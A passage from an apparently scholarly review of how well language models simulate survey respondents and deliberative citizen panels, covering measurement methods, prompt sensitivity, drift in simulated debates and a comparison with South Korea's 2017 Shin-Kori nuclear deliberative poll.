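2. Define the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers. On a rating scale the difference is the gap divided by the length of the scale, so answers of 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 differ by 3/9. For unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they do not.
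3. For each real respondent, find the distance to the nearest simulated one.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the distance that 95% of real respondents do not exceed. This shows how badly the simulation covers unusual people, without letting a handful of extreme cases decide the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 using each real respondent's nearest *other real* respondent, and divide.

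In symbols, with H for the human respondents and G for the generated ones:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H)

A value of 1 means that the simulated population is as close to the real respondents as another sample of real people would be. Suppose 95% of real respondents have another real person within a distance of 0.25, but the distance must be 0.30 for 95% of them to have a simulated counterpart. The value is then 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, so the simulated people are 20% too far away. The measure divides by the distance between real people because they differ from one another too, and a good synthetic population should resemble the public without copying each member.

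Kumagae and Kaneko applied the measure to the American part of the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into 730 overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, each defined by up to eight attributes, and had six models generate 100 people for each group. They also built comparison populations by simpler means and checked the measure on a separate set of real respondents.

| Source of the generated respondents | Respondent coverage gap |
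|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 |
| The same models after calibration | 1.13 to 1.15 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 |

A computer can build a simulated person by drawing the answer to each question independently, in proportion to how many real people gave it. The result might be an atheist who attends church weekly. All six language models still covered the real population worse than this method did. A Gaussian copula, which matches both the share of people giving each answer and how answers to pairs of questions tend to go together, came close to a human sample.

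Kumagae and Kaneko built the lottery and the copula from the real answers of the group in question, which gave both methods an advantage over the language models. The comparison therefore shows what such data make possible. The advantage did not come from copying the people being tested, because every language model still did worse on this survey when the researchers built both methods from one set of respondents and tested them on another.

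Calibration gives the language models some of the same help. It changes as few simulated answers as necessary, or shifts them along the scale, until the share giving each answer matches the human share. That brought the models slightly below the lottery's 1.16, but still well above the copula's 1.04. Once the shares match, any remaining advantage over the lottery must come from combining answers as real people do. This advantage was between 0.01 and 0.03 for the language models, compared with 0.12 for the copula.

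Kumagae and Kaneko also measured in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, this ratio was below 1 while the coverage gap was above 1. Their simulated people stayed close to some real people and left others without a counterpart, a pattern the researchers call contraction. These three models beat the lottery when the researchers used the median instead of the 95th percentile, so they represented typical respondents fairly well. They missed the unusual respondents, and a strong objection to a popular rule may well come from one of them.

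Larger models did not reliably fix this. On a smaller set of groups from the same survey, GPT-5.4 had a coverage gap of 1.20, compared with 1.27 for the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Flash-Lite, at 1.24 against 1.22. Both larger models moved further towards contraction. On the American National Election Studies they roughly matched the lottery, but the copula remained clearly ahead. Showing a model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, helped every model on both surveys, and Gemma 4 then beat the lottery on the World Values Survey with 1.11. No language model matched the copula in any setting the researchers tried. They tested only American respondents and did not test models fine-tuned on survey data.

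Simulating more people may capture some of the missing ones, since a larger crowd is likelier to contain someone close to any given respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko generated up to 10,000 people per group with three open models and compared them with 100 real ones. The gap fell to between 1.09 and 1.13, while the lottery reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people per group to match a second sample of 100 real people, and the improvement was already slowing.

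## How much the answers depend on wording, settings and model

Every simulated population described so far came from one prompt run on one model. The researcher had to decide how to describe each person, word the question and list the options, whether to accept a free reply, how random the sampling should be, and which model to use. These decisions have nothing to do with what the public thinks, so if changing one of them changes the result substantially, the result partly reflects that decision.

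### Option order and labels

The order of the answer options can change the conclusion drawn from a model's responses. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, without personas, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter. Every model leaned towards the letter A, whichever answer it labelled, and the smaller models did so most. On the question about sex, GPT-2 seemed to describe a population with too many women when the two options were in one order and too many men when they were reversed.

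To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The answers of raw models then came close to an even split on every question, whatever the real figures were. Such a model will most resemble the groups whose own answers are closest to an even split. If 52% of younger people and 80% of older people support a rule, a model that answers at random will look more like the younger group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer this as a simpler explanation for the kind of resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues reported. It also limits what shuffling the options can achieve, since shuffling cancels a preference for one letter by pulling the average towards an even split.

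Larger and newer models do better, though much depends on how the researcher collects the answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten open models to produce 32 million simulated answers to four American and German surveys of political attitudes. They presented each question in four layouts, with the options written out or marked by letters, and in the original or reversed order. They measured how often a simulated person gave the same answer in every layout, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers used the popular method of reading the probabilities of the model's first word, and 0.74 when software allowed the model to write only one of the listed options. Even with that restriction, some simulated voters changed their vote because of the layout.

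### Wording that moves people, and wording that moves only models

People also respond to wording. They tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, and they favour the first options on a written list. A faithful simulation should change its answers in response to the same survey changes that affect people's answers, and no others.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) used 2,578 pairs of questions to test whether models respond to changes in a question as people do. Some pairs differed in a way known to change people's answers, such as a leading phrase or a reversed list. Others differed only by typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, followed the human pattern for all five biases, and the spelling changes affected the answers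 of all nine.

Training on human ratings made the mismatch worse in one respect. Where spelling changes affected both a raw Llama 2 model and its chat version, the effect averaged 81% larger in the chat version. Tjuatja and colleagues also found that how well a model matched human opinion shares did not indicate whether it reacted to rewording as people do. A good match on one wording of a question therefore gives little assurance of a good match on another.

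Changing a single word in a prompt can also reverse a model's answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a political questionnaire of 62 statements and changed only the phrase that introduced each one. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt requested its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt requested its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The temperature was set to 0, so random sampling does not explain the reversals. The researchers did not test the variants on people, but few people would probably reverse a moral judgment because of that one word.

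### Answers that sound acceptable

Survey respondents often give the answer they expect others to approve of, which is called social desirability bias. Simulated respondents can show more of this bias than real ones. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 personas. For nine questions, they identified the most socially acceptable answer and measured how much further the simulated population leaned towards it than the real one did. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the average gap was +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini and +0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B. The acceptable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the gap may partly reflect political lean.

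Chapala and colleagues tried four remedies. The most successful was to ask how "this respondent" would judge a policy instead of asking the persona directly, a technique that also makes people more candid. On a question about racial diversity, this rewording, which also used more neutral language, cut the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's answers and the real ones from 0.43 to 0.27. It reduced the average size of the gap for GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller Llama model but increased it for the larger Llama model. Reversing the statement, telling the model to value logic, and promising that nobody would judge the answers did not reliably help. Surveys on sensitive subjects routinely make that promise because it eases the pressure on people, but it moved GPT-4.1 mini further from the real answers.

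Even the best remedy worked only on some questions. In both the 2020 and 2024 surveys, it helped GPT-4.1 mini on climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage, but failed on income inequality and health insurance. Chapala and colleagues could tell where it worked because they had the human answers. Without human answers, a researcher who rewords a question and gets a different result cannot tell whether the new wording removed an error or introduced one.

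### Closed or open answers

Most simulations offer a fixed list of answers. *Too Open for Opinion* argues for free text instead, and reports that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any open answers and only four relied mainly on them. Free text can bring up topics and minority views that the researcher did not think to list. It also gives readers a stated reason that they can check against the persona, and prevents a list of options from steering the reply. These advantages matter in a simulated mini-public, where whoever writes the list of options decides which outcomes are possible.

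Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers depended on whether and how they were made to choose from a fixed list. When the prompt listed the four options but did not insist on a choice, every model often failed to pick one, and four of the ten never picked one. In 95 of a sample of 100 such replies, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Earlier studies had usually forced a choice. The team tried several ways of doing so, including a plea that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the models reacted differently to each. The answers changed again in a fully open format.

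Researchers still have to choose how to sort open answers into categories before counting them. Ahnert and colleagues had each model classify its own free replies. In the largest models, agreement across the four layouts was 0.76, almost the same as with a restricted choice, and predictions of individuals' answers were slightly worse on three of the four surveys. The case for open answers rests more on the reasons they reveal than on better vote counts.

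### Persona, model and temperature

The results also depend on which facts the researcher includes in the persona. Chapala and colleagues measured the distance between GPT-4.1 mini's answers and the real ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.09 with the full persona of eight attributes, 0.19 without ideology and party, and 0.27 with no persona. A researcher who leaves out politics, perhaps hoping for a less partisan result, therefore gets noticeably less accurate answers.

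Changing the model under the same prompts mattered almost as much, with distances of 0.14 for the larger Llama model and 0.18 for the smaller. Jang and colleagues' Korean results also varied across six models, and Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same ChatGPT prompt a few months apart. A researcher who uses a commercial model may therefore be unable to repeat the simulation later.

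Temperature can change the majority answer as well as the spread of answers. Suppose 60% of the residents in the congestion-charge example own cars, and the model gives each owner a 45% chance of saying yes and each other resident an 80% chance. At temperature 1, support is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 80%, or 59%. At temperature 0, with the same model probabilities, every owner says no and every other resident says yes, so support is 40%. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a related distortion in simulated purchases of nappies, where temperatures below 1 exaggerated the leading brand's share and temperatures above 1 evened out the shares.

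Studies disagree about how much temperature matters. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that averages and spreads hardly changed across three temperatures. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), lowering the temperature increased the error under every prompting method. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that raising the temperature spread the answers out and brought them closer to human ones. But *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that without a persona, the answers bunched on a few options at any temperature, while adding information from one other questionnaire restored most of the real variety.

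### Reasoning and batches of questions

Having a model write out its reasoning before answering does not reliably improve a simulation. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent improvement, and *SocioBench* (2025) found that asking for a reason made little difference. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated shopping decisions, the match with human answers got steadily worse as the prompts demanded more explicit reasoning. The paper attributes this to the model committing to a single justification, which narrows the range of answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found that answers given after step-by-step reasoning clustered on particular options. Reasoning sometimes helps weaker models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found fairly consistent gains for a small model, OLMo 2 7B, but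 not for Claude 3.5, which sometimes exaggerated a difference after reasoning about it.

Researchers simulating idealized citizens might raise a model's reasoning setting to imitate people who have thought longer. If the simulated citizens then agree more, the result will look like the convergence that ideal deliberation is supposed to produce, although the setting alone may have caused it.

Another choice is whether to ask all the questions together. Lam and colleagues compared "slow" sampling, which sends each block of questions in a separate prompt and repeats the persona every time, with "fast" sampling, which sends the whole questionnaire at once. Most studies use the slow method, partly to stop earlier questions from influencing later ones. But human respondents remember earlier questions, so the fast method is closer to a real interview in that respect.

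The fast method took 3 seconds per simulated Singaporean, compared with 20 for the slow method, cost half as much, and did no worse overall. Its average error was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40. The two methods still gave different results on some questions. On a scale from 0 to 2 for whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, the real average was 0.52, the fast method's was 1.30 and the slow method's was 1.76. With both methods, the simulated opinions had less than a quarter of the real spread.

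### Many defensible versions of one study

The studies above mostly change one thing at a time, but a researcher makes all these choices together. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) built 252 versions of one simulation by varying the model (nine in all), the temperature or level of reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the way questions were grouped. Each version simulated the same 85 people answering two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

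One of the most accurate versions used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with detailed personas and separate questions. Changing only its temperature had these effects:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (real: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Some of this instability comes from the small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into halves, the correlation in one half typically differed from that in the other by 0.24, and the typical simulation was off by 0.26. But the simulations run at temperature 0, where the model's sampling adds little randomness, still covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78.

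Cummins then reran the study in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict a twelfth answer from eleven others, using 500 respondents and 66 versions of the simulation. Cummins scored each version on how closely the links between its answers matched those in the human data, with 1 being a perfect match. Argyle and colleagues' original simulation scored 0.72. The 53 versions that gave enough usable answers to compare scored from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so a different but reasonable design could have made the founding study of silicon sampling look much weaker or somewhat stronger. The best combination of model, temperature and persona detail in this test had done poorly in the first one, so the two tests don't identify a combination that works well in general.

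### Who decides a simulated vote

When human answers exist, researchers can use them to choose a prompt. Cummins suggests picking the version that does best on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. This worked fairly well with 500 respondents, as the chosen version's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with 85 respondents, where the chosen version matched the first half almost exactly but then gave a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.36 in the second half.

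A simulated original position has no human answers to check against. Suppose one defensible prompt gives 58% support for a principle that puts the worst off first, and another gives 44%. Nothing in the simulation shows which is right, so whoever picked the prompt has decided the outcome, perhaps without noticing. That defeats the purpose of a procedure meant to keep any one person's position from deciding the result.

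Some of this sensitivity is legitimate. Harsanyi and Rawls describe the choice behind the veil of ignorance differently, so a simulation's answers should reflect that difference. But no theory of justice gives a reason for the answers to depend on whether a principle comes first in a list, or whether the prompt asks for a "view" or a "thought".

Real procedures also depend on wording. Someone writes the question for a citizens' assembly and chooses the briefing material, but the members can ask what the question means, complain that it is loaded or propose another one. A simulated participant choosing between two options can do none of this, and the simulation's organizer can run many versions in private and publish only one.

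Publishing the results of every defensible version of a simulation gives readers more information than a single run and makes it harder for researchers to pick a convenient prompt. Cummins recommends listing these versions in advance and reporting all their results, sorted from lowest to highest in a specification curve. If 55 of 100 versions favour a principle and 45 oppose it, the simulation has not given a usable verdict. If 98 favour it, the result depends little on the choices that the researcher varied.

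Versions of a simulation can agree and still be wrong, because they may share an error. Suppose that true support for a rule is 45%, that the model's training adds 12 points under every prompt, and that four prompts add separate errors of −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. The simulated results are 51%, 55%, 59% and 63%. All four show a majority for a rule that most people oppose. Averaging them cancels the prompts' separate errors but leaves the 12-point error from training.

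In Lam and colleagues' data, the fast and slow methods missed the real average in the same direction on 24 of 27 questions. Under both methods, every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better living, while the real average was 1.48 out of 2. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, but all three models in Chapala and colleagues' study leaned on average towards the socially acceptable answer.

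Researchers also choose which versions to test. A hundred prompts that all describe the parties as cautious, or that all come from one research group, may agree because of what they have in common. Since the prompts are not a random sample, getting the same principle from 98 of them does not mean there is a 98% chance that people would choose it.

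## Whether simulated discussion changes minds as real discussion does

A simulated mini-public has to simulate how people move from their first answers to their final ones, and Leike doubted that the models of 2023 could imitate someone who learns about a subject and changes their mind. Models readily change sides in simulated debates, but they do so almost as often when nobody is there to persuade them.

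### Drift towards the model's own position

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had three models play supporters of the two main American parties. The debates covered four issues that sharply divide the parties: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. One Republican and one Democrat then debated with a third participant whose only instruction was "You are an American", which shows the model's default position when it isn't assigned a side. Before the debate and after each round, every participant privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

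The third participant's average rating held steady, and the partisans' ratings moved towards it. In GPT-3.5's debates it started closer to the Democrats on every issue except immigration, so the simulated Republicans gave up much of their position. The partisans drifted the same way when the researchers removed the third participant, and so did Republicans who talked only to other Republicans, becoming more moderate. Real people can do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which like-minded groups of Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarized.

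They then changed the model and kept the personas. They put 100 neutral political questions to a Republican persona, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on those answers. In new debates among the same personas, all of them shifted towards the Republican view, including on climate change. Since only the model had changed, this is good evidence that the model's own leaning causes the drift.

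Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found a similar pattern in larger groups. Ten personas discussed claims known to be true or false, such as that global warming is a hoax. Their opinions were at first spread evenly from strong agreement (+2) to strong disagreement (−2). At each of 100 steps, one persona wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its own opinion. On false claims, the average fell from 0 to −1.33 and the standard deviation from 1.49 to 0.60. When all ten began by strongly agreeing that warming was a hoax, the average still ended at −1.3. Answers also drifted towards the truth when each persona gave its opinion ten times without hearing from the others.

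Chuang and colleagues kept the personas' opinions apart by telling them to dismiss all information that contradicted their beliefs, which raised the final standard deviation to 1.24. But with that instruction, the researcher decides how much the simulated public resists changing its mind.

A supporter of simulation might defend drift towards the truth, since better-informed people would presumably stop believing that warming is a hoax. That argument doesn't justify drift on how serious a problem illegal immigration is, which depends partly on values. It also doesn't justify the drift of the fine-tuned model, whose debates about climate change moved away from the scientific view.

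A standard mathematical model of social influence, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, helps to show what is odd about this drift. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of what they hear and where they started:

next opinion = *s* × (opinions heard) + (1 − *s*) × (starting opinion)

Suppose two people start at 60 and 80 out of 100, and *s* is one half. They settle at about 67 and 73, within their starting range. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), one recent study found that model dialogues largely fit this equation, but the fit holds only for some families of models. Other families behave as if the last term held a fixed point of the model's own, the "hidden anchor". If that point is 30 for both people in the example, both end at 30, which is outside their starting range.

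### Korean personas before they speak

Jang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a simulated mini-public. They used six models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and eight two-sided policy questions from two Korean national surveys, such as whether to put environmental protection or economic growth first.

Before any debate, the 640 personas' answers were far from the public's. Across demographic groups, the average gap between GPT-6 Sol's personas and the survey was 29 percentage points, and no group's average gap was below 21. All the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of personas preferred tax benefits over cash support for families, compared with 56% of respondents. The personas missed the national figures by 31 points on average, whereas predicting an even split on every question would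 have missed them by 9.

The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. Adding a life story to the four basic attributes did not reduce the average gap, which was 30 points with the attributes alone and 31 with the full story.

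The researchers used three of the surveys' original environmental questions, in which each respondent chose a first and a second preference from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people who shared those attributes. This is variance collapse again, and in a debate it would leave group members with little to learn from one another.

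The other five models were at least 23 points off the national figures, and GPT-6 Sol was 33 points off with American personas and American survey questions. Raising the temperature to 1 left the Korean gap at 31 points.

### Debates that end where monologues end

Jang and colleagues put six personas in each debate, three who had chosen each position in the survey. They dropped one question because too few personas had taken the minority position, which left seven questions. After three rounds, between 35% and 50% of the personas had changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split had become a clear majority.

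The sealed monologue tests whether the participants persuaded one another. The same six personas speak for three rounds and vote privately after each round, but each sees only its own earlier turns. The table gives the average number of GPT-6 Sol's participants, out of six, who supported the position in the first column after the third round. Every room started with three supporters.

| Position | Debate | Sealed monologue |
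|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before new energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

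In five of the six models, debate and monologue differed overall by less than half a participant per room, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. In Qwen 3.8 Flash, the difference could have been as large as 0.68 participants.

Averages can hide differences between individual rooms, so the researchers also compared each debate with its matching monologue, and each monologue with a rerun. GPT-6 Sol's debates differed from their monologues by 0.32 participants more than the monologues differed from their reruns. On the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been fairly evenly divided, this gap was 1.2 participants. Hearing other participants therefore had some effect, mostly where the model did not strongly favor one answer.

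On six of the seven questions, rooms ended surprisingly close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. Sometimes the final majority held a position that nobody in the room had held at first. On five questions, the real public's opinion fell outside the range of the rooms' final opinions.

The participants' own speeches appear to change their answers much more than being asked the question again does. Asking the personas the same question again, with no speaking in between, changed only 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and left the rooms split about three to three. When the researchers added one line to the first speaking prompt telling each participant which side it supported, GPT-6 Sol's participants almost completely stopped changing sides. In the other models, between 1% and 27% still changed sides, down from 40 to 50%. In another test, participants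 first argued for a side the researchers had assigned them, and none changed sides. Hiding their own speeches from the prompt for the private vote raised the share who changed sides to 47%. Hiding the speeches of another participant on the same side had no effect.

Simulated respondents can therefore change their minds half the time if the prompt leaves out one line stating their earlier position, and almost never if it includes that line. Both prompts are reasonable, though real people do know which side they were on before the discussion.

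### What a good transcript can show

Someone reading these debates would probably think the participants were listening. Jang and colleagues had two other companies' models score 35 of the debates on measures researchers use for human deliberation. The share of turns that answered a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. The number of distinct reasons each participant had given grew from 2.3 to 4.1, and 76% of participants gave reasons for both sides.

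The sealed monologues scored at least as well as the debates on the measures that apply to monologues. On how well participants justified their positions, scored from 0 to 3, monologues averaged 2.15 and debates 1.95. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as a set of rooms in which 47% of participants did on every measure except appeals to the common good, including how often participants answered one another's points (0.96 against 0.85).

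The likely next turn in a debate transcript acknowledges the last speaker's point. In a simulated debate about a congestion charge, a nurse might say that the shopkeeper is right about delivery costs but that cleaner air matters more, and then vote for the charge. Her vote may not depend on what the shopkeeper said, even though her reply does. To find out, a researcher has to change or remove the shopkeeper's remark and see whether the nurse votes differently. A single transcript can't be used to test this because it records only one version of the debate.

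The quality scores are also not very reliable. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the turns by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for respect but only 0.19 for justification and 0.28 for answering earlier points.

The monologue result shows that a change of opinion in a simulated debate is not by itself a sign of persuasion. People also change their minds by thinking alone, but the study had no human version of the sealed monologue, so it cannot show how much of the change in a real mini-public would happen without the discussion.

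### The 2017 poll on two nuclear reactors

Simulated discussion can be tested against a real one, the Shin-Kori deliberative poll. South Korea's newly elected president had halted two half-built reactors and asked a citizen panel whether to finish them. The organizers interviewed 20,006 people by phone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, an online archive of participatory projects, describes what followed. The organizers chose 500 of the 5,981 people willing to take part, and 471 stayed to the end. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook and could watch 11 video lectures and put questions to experts. They then spent three days together in October, in moderated groups of nine or ten. Some complained that an hour per session was too short for everyone to speak.

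In the final vote, 59.5% chose to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them (Jung 2017, *Korea Times*). But 53.2% wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018, *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*) infers that participants put safety first and favoured a gradual reduction, but judged that alternatives could not replace nuclear power at once.

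Jang and colleagues used records of the first survey to build 498 simulated participants for each model, matching the panel on sex, age and initial opinion. Each persona consisted of the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The participants answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those choosing a side who chose to resume construction.

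| | First survey | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

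The simulated panels started between 29% and 89%, and all six ended with a majority for abandoning the reactors. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five models, while information raised it slightly in the real panel. The models distinguished groups better than they had on the policy surveys. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, but their figures for individual groups were 10 to 32 points off.

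A simple forecast of no change would have beaten every one of these simulations. Assuming no change after the first survey gives a final figure of 57.0%, 2.2 points too low, and assuming no change during the three-day session gives 59.3%, 0.1 points too high. After their debates, the simulated panels missed the final figure by 10 to 29 points, and by 17.7 on average. Their answers to the first survey had missed it by 17.8 on average, so the summaries and debates brought them almost no closer overall.

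The comparison somewhat favors the simple forecast, because it starts from a survey of real people and because opinion among those who took a side happened to be stable. The forecast would fail badly on a poll that produced a large swing. But the expensive part of a deliberative poll is bringing people together, so an organizer who simulated that part to save money could usually afford the first survey.

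### What the stable share leaves out

The figures in the table exclude everyone who had not chosen a side, which hides much of the change in the real panel. Jang and colleagues report in an appendix that 35.8% of the panel was undecided at the first survey and 3.3% after the three-day session. Among the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for abandoning the reactors rose from about 28% to 39%. Isozaki also found that undecided people formed opinions during the process and that most of them came to favour resuming. The whole-panel figures still show only net changes, in which switches in opposite directions cancel out, because the committee did not release individual records from the later surveys.

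Including the undecided also changes how the simple forecast performs. The forecast that nothing changes has an error of 32 to 33%, measured as the share of the panel that would have to change its answer to turn the forecast into the result. All six models had smaller errors, between 13% and 29%, when their simulated participants could answer "undecided" after the debate.

But the models did not beat a slightly more thoughtful forecast. Anyone could guess that most undecided people would decide by the end. If they all split in the same proportion as those who had already chosen, the forecast is 57% for resuming, 43% for abandoning and nobody undecided. That is wrong by only about 3.5%, while two random samples from the same population would differ by about 3%. The models also predicted the share of undecided people poorly, with figures after the debate ranging from zero for both GPT-6 models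 to 27% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In another version, the researchers told each simulated participant which side the real respondent had chosen in the first survey, unless the respondent had been undecided. The final simulated shares for resuming were then 43% to 54%, closer to the panel's, mostly because participants stayed on the side they were given. Even participants whose own answer after the summaries disagreed with that side ended on it at least 88% of the time. The improvement therefore came from real data about the respondents and is little evidence about the discussion.

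### Who makes the argument, and which plant it is about

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument matters. Each participant read one argument against the side it had taken after the summaries. The researchers kept the wording the same but attributed the argument to the participant's own last turn, to an expert, to another member of the group, or to nobody. The table gives the percentage of participants that then took the side the argument supported.

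| Model | Another participant | Expert | No source | Own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

In every model, an argument persuaded fewer participants when it came from another member of the group than when it had no source. A simulated debate consists of arguments from fellow participants, so this helps explain why debates and monologues end up so alike. Real people may also trust an expert more than a neighbour, but nobody ran the test on the real panel. The high figures for the participant's own last turn probably reflect consistency more than persuasion. If the prompt includes a speech for resuming that the participant supposedly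 just made, a vote for resuming fits the conversation.

Memory of the real outcome does not explain the results. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the reactors renamed Garam 1 and 2 and most local place names disguised. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final figure, and three moved further away. GPT-6 Luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, so the real name may have raised its support. A model could still have recognized the case from the summaries, which mentioned a recent earthquake at Gyeongju and gave the project's actual costs.

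The researchers list several other limits. Their simulated session was much more limited than the real one. It replaced the sourcebook and lectures with two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, and it had no experts or moderators. A persona with only five attributes leaves out most of what a respondent brought to the discussion. The debates covered three policy areas in one country. The researchers also cannot say why a simulated participant's own speeches influence its vote so strongly. The participant might be persuading itself by producing reasons, staying consistent with what it said earlier, or treating a restated position as an instruction.

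These limits weaken the Shin-Kori comparison more than they weaken the monologue result. A simulation with longer briefings and fuller personas might come closer to the real 2017 panel. But the monologue test compares one simulation with another, so it doesn't depend on how well either one resembles that panel.

### Speaking for one absent member

Jarrett and colleagues set their models the easier task of standing in for one person at one step of a group process. The model starts with an opinion the person wrote, which gives it much more information than a list of attributes would, and it has to write only that person's critique of the mediator's draft.

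The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1,332 group sessions and tested them on 330 other sessions with new people and new questions. One real participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller model's output only expressed agreement with the draft, while the larger model's output also repeated the warning about people leaving.

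They then fed the substitutes' critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. Critiques from models without fine-tuning produced statements that left participants clearly worse off. With fine-tuned models, the loss was small or absent, even when every member of the group had a substitute. This is better evidence of faithful representation than anything in the Korean study, but it rests on another model's estimate of how much each participant would agree with a statement rather than on the participants' own answers.

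The mediator may also have made the task easier. When the researchers replaced only one critique, the choice of substitute made little difference to the statement, and they observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest. Suppose one resident objects that the congestion charge would ruin her business, and the mediator ignores her objection. Even a substitute critique with no useful content would then lead to almost the same statement, so it would seem to represent her well only because her own critique had no influence.

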